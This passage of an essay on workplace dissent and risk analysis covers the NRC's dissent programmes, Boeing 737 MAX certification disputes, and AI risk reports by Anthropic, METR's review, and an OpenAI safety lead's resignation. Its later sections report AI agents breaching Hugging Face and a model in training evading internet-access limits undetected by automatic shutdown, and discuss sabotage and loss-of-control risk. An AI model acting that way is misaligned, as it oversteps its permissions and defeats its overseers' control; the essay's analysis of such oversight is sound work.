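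The NRC reviewed both of its dissent processes in 2018. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), John Harrison of the agency's enforcement office collected more than 400 concerns from earlier assessments, staff surveys, written comments and interviews. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes worked, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly complained about the time and effort they took.

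Harrison found that some employees might keep quiet because they doubted the process would reach the right decision, and others because they feared negative consequences. One person's bad experience could also silence colleagues who heard about it. Peck's account of the Inspector General's inquiry shows how this might happen even when it ends well for the dissenter.

These are reports of what people thought, and the NRC had little other evidence. Data from its tracking systems confirmed the complaints about delay but did not cover the other concerns, such as whether reviewers were independent. The success rate of filings would not show whether those concerns were justified, because a low rate could mean either that reviewers were rejecting good objections or that most objections were weak. A better test would be to have outside experts judge a sample of old cases without knowing how the agency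 had ruled.

Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep the programmes even if they never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent reason for an employer to have such a programme, but people who live near a reactor benefit only if dissent sometimes catches a mistake. Harrison did hold that the agency must avoid both valid objections that nobody raises and valid objections that fail to change a decision.

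The 2023 rules include several of his recommendations, such as a list of experts who can quickly assess a new filing and suggest ways to resolve it. These changes should save managers time, but it is harder to predict whether they will reassure employees who doubt the process.

### How far a dissenter should defer

If a panel and two senior officials have rejected an employee's objection, she has some evidence that she is wrong. Philosophers discuss how much such evidence should count by imagining disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly.

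David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic and split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither can reasonably stay confident just because the calculation was their own. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), calls his version of this position the equal weight view. He argues that someone who always favoured her own side against a peer could conclude, after enough disagreements, that she was the better judge, without checking who had been right.

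Thomas Kelly gave the best-known defence of the steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argues that if one of two peers has judged the evidence correctly and the other has not, the first need not give way merely because the other disagrees. Kelly later allowed that a peer's opinion is itself evidence, but still denied that it cancels out the original evidence. The difficulty is that each peer usually thinks they are the one who judged correctly.

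Suppose an inspector puts the chance of a serious reactor accident at 1 in 10,000 a year and her agency puts it at 1 in a million. If she gives the agency equal weight, she still has to decide how to average the two figures. The table, which uses invented numbers throughout, assumes that an accident would kill 1,000 people and that the reactor will run for another 20 years:

| Estimate | Annual probability | Chance of an accident in 20 years | Expected deaths in 20 years |
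| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Agency | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 |

The arithmetic mean, half the sum of the two probabilities, is the right choice if she thinks one of the figures is correct but cannot tell which, because the expected deaths are then halfway between 2 and 0.02. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is a tenth of her figure and ten times the agency's. It makes more sense if both figures are rough estimates of the same quantity and each could be too high or too low by a large factor.

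If the risk threshold is 1 in a million a year, the reactor's risk is about 50 times the threshold using the arithmetic mean and 10 times using the geometric mean, so she can defer a great deal and still object. If the threshold is 1 in 50,000, the risk exceeds it only using the arithmetic mean, so whether she still has grounds to object depends on which average she uses.

Being outnumbered matters less than one might expect. If nine experts put the probability at 1 in a million and only she puts it at 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is still about 1 in 92,000, though the geometric mean falls to about 1 in 630,000. Both calculations treat the nine as independent. If they all relied on the same staff analysis, they should count for much less, so Peck was right to care who sat on his panel.

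Peck's dispute had no midpoint of this kind, because PG&E either needed a licence amendment or did not, but he could still have become less sure. Suppose he was 95% confident at first that it needed one, and 50% confident after the panel's answer. An even chance that a nuclear plant is outside its licence is a strong reason to ask for an amendment, which requires paperwork and perhaps a hearing. It is a much weaker reason to shut down two reactors that generate enough electricity for more than three million people, especially if nobody sees an immediate danger. The agency's disagreement should have affected the remedy he asked for more than his decision to file.

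A dissenter should also report her original estimate, and her reasons for it, before averaging it with other people's. If the inspector adjusts her estimate to 1 in 100,000 before anyone has heard her, the panel never learns that a competent person arrived at 1 in 10,000, or why. She should use the adjusted estimate to decide whether to take a more drastic step, such as going to a newspaper.

### Reporting as an ordinary duty

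Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019) that people who hold office in an organisation owe one another an account of how they use the powers of that office. In their view, reporting wrongdoing is part of this ordinary accountability rather than a heroic act when everything else has failed, and an organisation should provide channels for it. They base the duty on the employee's role, whereas De George bases it on how much harm the employee can prevent, and Davis on whether the employee's own work contributes to the wrong.

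This describes Peck better than either of the older theories. For five years, his job as an inspector was to check whether PG&E kept to its licence, and he would have been neglecting that job if he had thought the company was breaking the licence and said nothing. He did not need to show that an earthquake was likely or that his filing would succeed. NRC rules similarly make every employee responsible for raising differing views informally as soon as possible, though filing a formal opinion is optional.

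Ceva and Bocchiola's account fits less well where nobody has done anything wrong, since a colleague who honestly reads a safety analysis differently is not abusing his office. Peck's case is borderline, because he accused the agency of accepting a risk in a way its own rules did not allow, while the agency thought it was applying those rules. His duty to raise the question still seems clear. It is much less clear that his office required him to continue after the appeal, once people with the authority to interpret the licence had considered and rejected his reading.

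Dissent through a formal channel is still a matter of conscience, because a form, a case number and paid time to prepare do not change who is at risk or the reasons for speaking. They mainly make objecting easier and safer, so silence is harder to excuse. An engineer may be free to stay quiet if objecting would end her career, but usually not if she risks only an awkward month with her manager. Using the channel is therefore less heroic than going to the press, but more likely to be a duty. This holds only if the agency actually protects people who file. If it punishes them, their colleagues have a better excuse for saying nothing.

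## The Boeing 737 MAX, overruled specialists and a forecast of crashes

Michael Peck lost his argument at the NRC after a panel of colleagues sided with the agency. At the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, specialists who objected to part of the Boeing 737 MAX's design persuaded both groups that reviewed the dispute, but a manager overruled them. The defect they described has not caused a crash. About two years later, FAA staff forecast that a different defect would cause about 15 fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed it. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, and one crashed 14 weeks later.

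Much of the evidence on both episodes comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is based on an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

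### The rudder cables

A jet engine that breaks up can throw fragments through the rest of the aircraft. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines to its rudder and other controls, and 112 people died when the plane crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa. Federal rules require manufacturers to take design precautions to minimise this danger. Duplicate sets of cables control the 737's rudder, and according to HeraldNet's *New safety issues raised on Boeing 737 Max and 787 Dreamliner*, they must be far enough apart that debris is unlikely to cut them all.

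In 1997 the FAA accepted the cables on an earlier 737 but warned Boeing that new engines would mean another review, and the MAX had new, larger engines. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX met the rule without a design change, and at least six specialists refused to agree. A four-person oversight board then asked a panel of four engineers and two managers to investigate. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' approach fell below the minimum level of safety in the rules, and the board agreed. The manager responsible for the decision answered that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

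In *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials whose objections were overruled, including four managers and a pilot. The committee accepted that managers may overrule specialists, but complained that nobody had given these officials a substantive and persuasive rebuttal. At a hearing cited in the report, Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, defended the practice, saying that the managers are experts too and may take a broader view.

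Dickson is right that a regulator can't wait for unanimity. The rule also leaves room for a difference of professional opinion, because "minimise" cannot mean removing all danger at any cost. But a manager with a broader view ought to be able to explain it. The specialists had said the cables needed better protection, and the reply that the FAA had followed its procedures did not address that. A better reply would have compared the cost of moving the cables with the risk of leaving them where they were.

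### How FAA staff arrived at 15 crashes

The other defect was in MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high into the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Few pilots had heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's permission. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded crews how to recover but did not name MCAS.

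On 3 December, FAA staff estimated the risk to the rest of the fleet. FAA's *TARAM Handbook* describes the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. Applied to MCAS, the calculation multiplies:

1. the amount of flying, based on a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years;
2. how often a sensor fails in a way that sets off MCAS;
3. the chance that the crew then fails to recover, which the staff put at 1 in 100;
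4. the number of people on board, plus 5% for people on the ground.

The FAA's risk assessment predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must issue at least a directive for any result above 0.02, and it had already done so.

The two totals are consistent, since they imply 190 deaths per crash, or about 181 people on board and nine on the ground, which is reasonable for this aircraft. Accounts differ on the fleet's life. The calculations below use 30 years, which means a crash about every two years, but Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years, which would mean one about every three.

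The sensor-failure rate follows from the other figures. If 1 crew in 100 fails to recover, 15.4 crashes require 1,540 false activations. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years gives 144,000 aircraft-years, so MCAS would misfire about once every 94 aircraft-years. Assuming a round figure of 3,000 flying hours a year per aircraft, that is about once every 280,000 hours.

A misfire that rare would have been acceptable if pilots could reliably handle it. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as "Major", and SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, notes that this rating allows up to one failure per 100,000 flight hours. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, instead cited the usual limit for failures that destroy an aircraft, which is one per billion flight hours. The forecast was one crash per 28 million flight hours, about 36 times that limit.

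### The eight months before the fix

The decision to keep the MAX flying is easier to defend than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests, because the forecast assumed 30 years without a fix to MCAS. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and Dickson said the agency had made the forecast to help decide how quickly to require one, FlightGlobal reported. The relevant risk in deciding whether to ground the plane was therefore the risk over about eight months, with a much smaller fleet.

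Boeing's customers had about 240 of the aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by the following March. An average of 400 over the eight months would give about 267 aircraft-years of flying and 2.9 false activations. The table shows how the result depends on the pilots:

| Crews who fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in eight months | Expected deaths in eight months |
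| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 | 54 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 | 270 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 35, which is far less alarming than a forecast of 15 crashes but still high for an airliner.

The assumption about pilots was weak. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose a similar figure for a different aircraft problem by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers differed wildly, and he settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

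By December 2018 there was also some direct evidence, because MCAS had misfired on two known flights, both by the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered, and the second crashed the next day. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two misfires is about 2%. An FAA analyst could fairly have answered that neither crew had seen the directive, and that nobody would have been studying the fault if the second crew had also recovered. Those are reasons to expect later crews to fail less than half the time, but they hardly justify expecting a failure rate fifty times lower after crews read a notice that didn't mention MCAS.

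The pilots' task was also harder than the calculation suggests. The same bad sensor could shake the control column, make the controls heavier and set off as many as four other warnings. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that when failures are linked like this, one usually makes the next more likely. A crew that can handle a runaway trim system when nothing else is wrong may not manage it with several misleading alarms going off.

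The later record supports the FAA's sensor estimate but contradicts its pilot estimate. The fleet had flown for very roughly 280 aircraft-years before regulators grounded it in March 2019. The implied sensor rate would produce three misfires in that time, and three are known to have occurred. If pilots had failed to handle 1 in 100 misfires, as the FAA estimated, the expected number of crashes from those three would have been 0.03, but they caused two. Two of the misfires happened on the same aircraft on consecutive days, so the close match on sensors is partly luck, but the error about the pilots is too large for luck to explain.

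### When grounding is worth its cost

A utilitarian would say the FAA should have grounded the fleet if the deaths this prevented outweighed the harm it caused. If every misfire before July had ended in a crash, about 540 people would have died, so grounding would save 540 lives times the share of crews who would fail to prevent a crash. Suppose grounding would have cost $1 billion, and the same money could save 100 lives elsewhere. Leaving aside the objections to pricing lives raised by the Pinto case, grounding is then worthwhile if more than about 1 crew in 5 would fail.

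By this reckoning the FAA's decision followed from its estimate, since the $1 billion needed to save five people could save 100 if spent elsewhere. An official who expected half the crews to fail should have grounded the fleet at once. The FAA and this official might agree completely about ethics and sensors, and differ only in their professional opinion of how pilots would respond, with about 265 lives depending on who was right.

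The official would not need to be sure, either. Someone who gave the figure of 1 in 2 a 40% chance of being right, and 1 in 100 a 60% chance, should expect about 111 deaths, which is enough. As in the heater example, the worse possibility contributes most of the expected harm. The National Academies recommended that the FAA write down how it will account for such uncertainty in its decisions.

The FAA had options short of grounding the aircraft. It could have stopped Boeing from delivering more of them, which would have kept nearly 150 out of service between the two crashes. It could also have required simulator practice, which would have directly addressed the weakest number in the forecast. In January 2019 Boeing proposed the lightest form of training on the revised MCAS, which pilots could complete by reading. Stopping deliveries or requiring simulator practice would have cost much less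 than grounding, so a lower risk would have been enough to justify either.

The more crashes an employee forecasts, the stronger her reason to act. An FAA analyst might think 1 crew in 10 will fail, and have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the fleet grounded by writing to the head of aviation safety. Her letter would then save 2.7 lives in expectation, or about 13 if she thinks half will fail. Either number would justify writing the letter, and the larger one would justify risking much more.

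Somebody did need to write that letter. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee who had seen the forecast before the second crash.

Going to a newspaper would have required more care. A headline about 15 crashes would have been accurate but would have misled passengers about their risk that winter. The analyst would also have owed them the eight-month figure and her reasons for doubting the assumption about pilots.

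### Judging an objection by its evidence or by its outcome

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had misfired again. FAA staff ran a new risk analysis on 12 March, and the agency grounded the fleet the next day.

DeFazio was wrong to say later that the December forecast had tragically proved correct. The chance of a crash in those 14 weeks was about 1 in 100 on the forecast's figures, but more than 1 in 3 if half of all crews would fail. The crash was therefore strong evidence that the FAA had underestimated the danger. The FAA was right to change its estimate afterwards, but an employee deciding whether to object in December did not have that evidence.

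Suppose the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor had lasted until the fix arrived. Even if half of all crews would have failed, there was about a 1 in 4 chance of reaching the end of July without another crash. Anyone who had demanded a grounding in December would then have looked like an alarmist, even though the same evidence would have made their case just as good.

The specialists who objected to the rudder cables are in roughly that position. Suppose the cables would cause one crash in every 50 million flights. After 5 million flights, there would still be a 90% chance of no crash, so the absence of one is very weak evidence about whether they were right. Their objection has to be judged by what they knew in 2016, which was the rule, the Sioux City crash and the FAA's 1997 warning. Two reviews then supported them. That seems ample justification for objecting and for taking the dispute through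 every internal channel.

The case gives weaker support for going to the press at the time. The specialists had shown that the design probably broke a rule, but not that it was likely to kill anyone, and the FAA had accepted the cables on the previous 737 for nearly twenty years. A letter to the department's inspector general or to Congress would have been easier to defend, since either could have asked the manager for reasons.

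Outcomes are more useful for judging people who object often. Before the FAA certified Boeing's 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in a steel container, but managers did not support the idea. Two batteries failed in January 2013, with fire and smoke, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing fitted a vented steel container. DeFazio cited the 787 and similar disputes as a sign that the specialists are usually right. They may be, but disaster investigators tend to collect the warnings that came true. To know how far to trust the specialists, the FAA would also need to count the times it overruled them and nothing was wrong.

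### What Boeing's engineers raised internally

Boeing had evidence about pilots' reaction times that the FAA's analysts lacked. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated misfire, and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. Boeing engineers recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company could find no record that anyone had told the FAA.

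Several of those who knew were authorised representatives, Boeing employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. They didn't report the result because no rule specifically required it. Another representative asked in 2016 what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, and one asked about faulty sensor data. Colleagues explained both concerns away, and neither reached the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

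Asking a colleague a question was a reasonable start. But Boeing had appointed these employees to act for the regulator, so passing on a serious doubt was part of their job, as it was for Peck. The simulator result was a good reason for the FAA to test more crews, although it came from one pilot and could not alone show that half of all crews would fail.

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who had worked on cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash. The Seattle Times reported that he accused managers of rejecting a backup called synthetic airspeed because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The system calculates the aircraft's speed from other data, which can help expose a faulty sensor. Ewbank acknowledged that nobody could be certain the system would have prevented the crashes.

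The strength of his complaint depends on what the managers knew when they turned the system down. Boeing already used it on the 787, so they knew it was practical. If they rejected this safeguard mainly because avoiding extra training would help sell the plane, it would have been fair to object even if no MAX had ever crashed.

### The 2020 law and what followed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened the FAA's direct oversight of certification. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA, and managers can face penalties for interfering with employees who do checks on the agency's behalf. A Boeing representative who found a result like the one from 2012 could no longer say that no rule required anyone to report it.

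The Act also required the National Academies review of the FAA's forecasting method. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX forecast with the reviewers, who found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general separately told the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and that the FAA agreed.

Progress on day-to-day oversight was slower. The FAA had promised to carry out 14 earlier recommendations from the inspector general by 2025, according to Airfreight News' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. In January 2024, a badly installed panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, causing no serious injuries. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded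 that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective, and made 16 more recommendations.

In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. Boeing employees are therefore checking their employer's work for the regulator again, and the FAA depends on them to report what they find.

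## AI risk reports, the reviewers who disagreed and an author who resigned

For the 737 MAX, the FAA could start its risk assessment from the size of the fleet, a rate of sensor failures and two known misfires. No AI model has yet caused the kinds of disaster that most worry AI developers, so the risk reports they publish rest on argued judgment instead of accident statistics. In 2026 an outside reviewer accepted one company's conclusion but not its reasons, and the man who had led the writing of another company's safety reports resigned without disputing any particular figure.

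### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried out the format in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in February. The company rated three risks "very low": models sabotaging organisations that rely on them, automated research, and known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from new chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

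None of these verdicts has a number attached. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood, although the value at stake could be several times that of any other danger in the report. Its worry is that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or let AI systems with dangerous goals take control. The argument that this risk was very low has roughly five steps:

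1. Such a catastrophe becomes plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance research in an important field.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for the others.
3. A model that cannot do an entry-level researcher's job is far from doing nearly everything.
4. Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not do that job.
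5. The risk was therefore very low.

Most of the evidence concerned the fourth step:

| Evidence | Result | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard problems from a public software test | About 21 of 45 solved | Tests coding more than research |
| First set of internal research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks | Too easy to measure further progress |
| Second set of internal research tasks | 0.613 | A score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
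| Survey of 16 technical staff | Anthropic reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold | Depends on opinion |
| Tracking the pace of progress | Roughly steady | Anthropic had low confidence in it |

The tests could no longer determine the answer, so the verdict depended mainly on the survey. Staff judged whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools around it.

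### What METR criticised

In May 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR accepted the report's verdict but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, namely its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any important field.

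METR's main complaint about the survey was that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace a researcher would bring a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Staff would have ticked "unlikely" whether they thought there was a 1% or a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 was such a model, but the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 250 in the second.

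Five of the 16 participants had first given a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the people who had given reassuring answers. Rechecking only the higher answers tends to reduce their number, even when it is done honestly. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

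The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a level of danger in or out, and they answered questions in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its own trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

METR also objected that ruling out full automation might not be enough, because AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the overall direction. It thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but noted that Anthropic had not argued for this. For future surveys, METR asked for more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%. It also wanted other measures of progress, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on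 AI research.

### What would have given the dispute moral weight

METR graded its criticisms as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for flaws that would make it reject the main conclusion. It rated none of them critical. METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but disagreed about how much a survey can prove. They did not argue over how much risk is acceptable, so their dispute was almost purely a difference of professional opinion.

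The dispute still mattered in practice, because a survey with these faults might have given the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model. METR's review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time it was finished, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppressed evidence would have changed the nature of the dispute. If managers had pressed the five employees to change their answers, a colleague who knew of it would have had good reason to tell METR, which saw only summaries of those conversations. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, and it found the report's account of the survey generally consistent with the unpublished material it saw. In its review of the pilot report, METR (2025) also judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a separate assessment of AI agents used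 inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the redactions themselves, so a reviewer's assessment of them is useful.

A reviewer's word is less reliable if the company controls what the reviewer may publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the automated research section, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR wants companies to be able only to redact in future. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, an employee who knew its contents would have had a much stronger reason to speak out than the survey's faults provided, because the public would have been left with a verdict whose weaknesses the company was hiding.

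It would also have mattered morally if Anthropic had fixed its verdict in advance. NASA officials came close to this when they treated the shuttle's need to be safe as evidence that it was safe. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 very low even though the model had scored too high for the test to rule out entry-level ability. That is some reason for suspicion, but a high score on one set of tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and Anthropic published the score. An instruction to write "very low", given before the survey results came back, would be much stronger evidence of a fixed verdict.

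### Why the misalignment rating rose in August

Anthropic's second report, published on 14 August 2026, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a fully informed, reasonable person would find something in a model's processing unethical or clearly objectionable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its own arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating.

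That is less contradictory than it sounds. As with the gas heater, much of a small risk can come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If surprising incidents had raised that chance from 1% to 5%, the heater's overall risk would have roughly tripled, even though the safety team's argument had not changed.

A harder criticism concerns how the parts of the assessment add up. The August report divides most of the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each part it multiplies three quantities:

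probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic gave a separate rating of "low" to the risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the total risk must then be at least low. This is sound if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. But thezvi also noted that the labels have no strict definition. The February report called the risk from automated research "low" in one passage and "very low" in others.

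Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the August report and published the review, which revealed that senior people inside the company had argued both for and against the higher rating. Anyone on the losing side had an ordinary professional disagreement, as long as the people deciding had heard the arguments. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

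The same report corrected one of the risk ratings from February. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on the accounts of about 50,000 contractors. A later check found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic now rates the February risk from known weapons as low instead of very low. The February report had left out a scenario, which is a fault of method, but the same statement would have been deceptive if an author had known about the gap and kept quiet.

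Anthropic also changed its risk threshold for new kinds of weapon, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new definition. An employee who objected to the change would be disputing how much danger is acceptable, and better test results would not settle that. As thezvi accepts, rules sometimes need loosening, but a company that loosens one just as its products approach it should have to make an unusually good case.

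### Robinson's objection to trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, a few weeks after a researcher had left Anthropic over similar fears. He explained why in The Atlantic, and his complaint was not about a rating. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

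Under its practice of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection to stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

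The value of extra safeguards depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss a problem one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a single mistake switches off all three, they all miss it about one time in 90. Something like this happened with Anthropic's contractors, when one setting disabled both the filters and the logs that might have revealed the gap.

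OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It said it was also tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Its recent actions partly support this reply. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that OpenAI had just cancelled a launch after the model failed its safety tests, and had stopped training its most advanced models.

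Robinson could answer that pausing after something goes wrong is still trial and error. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a detailed Hebrew account of his essay, describes two incidents he cited, both disclosed by OpenAI. In the summer, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company improved its security, but a model in training later got past limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Two incidents are too few to judge a company's culture, but the second suggests that OpenAI had not learned enough from the first.

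Robinson also asked for new science to ensure, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will choose safely when nobody is watching (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the passage). This matters because the comparison with reactors and airports has limits. Engineers understand how a cable or a valve fails far better than anyone understands how an AI model will behave, and redundancy works best against anticipated failures. Some aviation rules also came from disasters such as the 737 MAX crashes.

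### When a mistake cannot be undone

If each launch of a new model has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure over 12 launches, the number whose reports Robinson oversaw, is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. After a leak of customers' data, the company can compensate the customers and fix the flaw, which makes later users safer. Nobody could use the lesson after a permanent loss of human control over AI, and Robinson argued that if such a loss is possible, there may be no second attempt.

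Deaths in cars and aircraft are also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not set AI apart. But Ford could recall the Pinto and the FAA could ground the MAX to protect people who had not yet crashed. Trial and error can be justified when most of the people at risk survive to benefit from the correction, but that justification does not apply to a failure that affects everyone at once.

OpenAI's best argument is that small failures will come before large ones. A company that releases models while still fairly weak can find flaws that no laboratory test would reveal, and METR relied partly on months of public use when it accepted Anthropic's verdict. This method may be safer than building in private until a much stronger model is ready if dangerous behaviour grows gradually, but the earlier releases may give no useful warning if it can appear suddenly. Competent people disagree about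 which is more likely, and to that extent Robinson's dispute with OpenAI is a difference of professional opinion.

The disagreement becomes moral when the company has to decide what to do before anyone knows who is right. Learning by trial and error then means exposing people to the risk. If the risk is a worldwide loss of control, it falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to it and cannot avoid it. OpenAI's expertise in AI gives it no special authority to accept that risk on their behalf. By Rudner's argument, a mistake this serious also calls for unusually strong evidence of safety. Fixing problems as they appear is therefore adequate only for problems the company would survive and could repair. This does not prove Robinson right about OpenAI, which says it does stop before its models outgrow its safeguards.

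Robinson's public criticism needed less justification than a leak would have, because the incidents he relied on were already public and he accused nobody of bad faith. As an author of safety reports, he also had a reason to leave that most of his colleagues lacked. A careful report makes a launch look careful, even when every sentence in it is accurate, so an author who thinks the company is not being careful enough may reasonably stop writing such reports. This does not create a duty to resign, because outsiders need accurate reports and the next author might write worse ones. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson was still working out how labs would put his remedy into practice, so OpenAI's managers have a serious criticism but no definite change to accept or refuse.

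## Anthropic in September 2026, where one researcher resigned and another agreed and stayed

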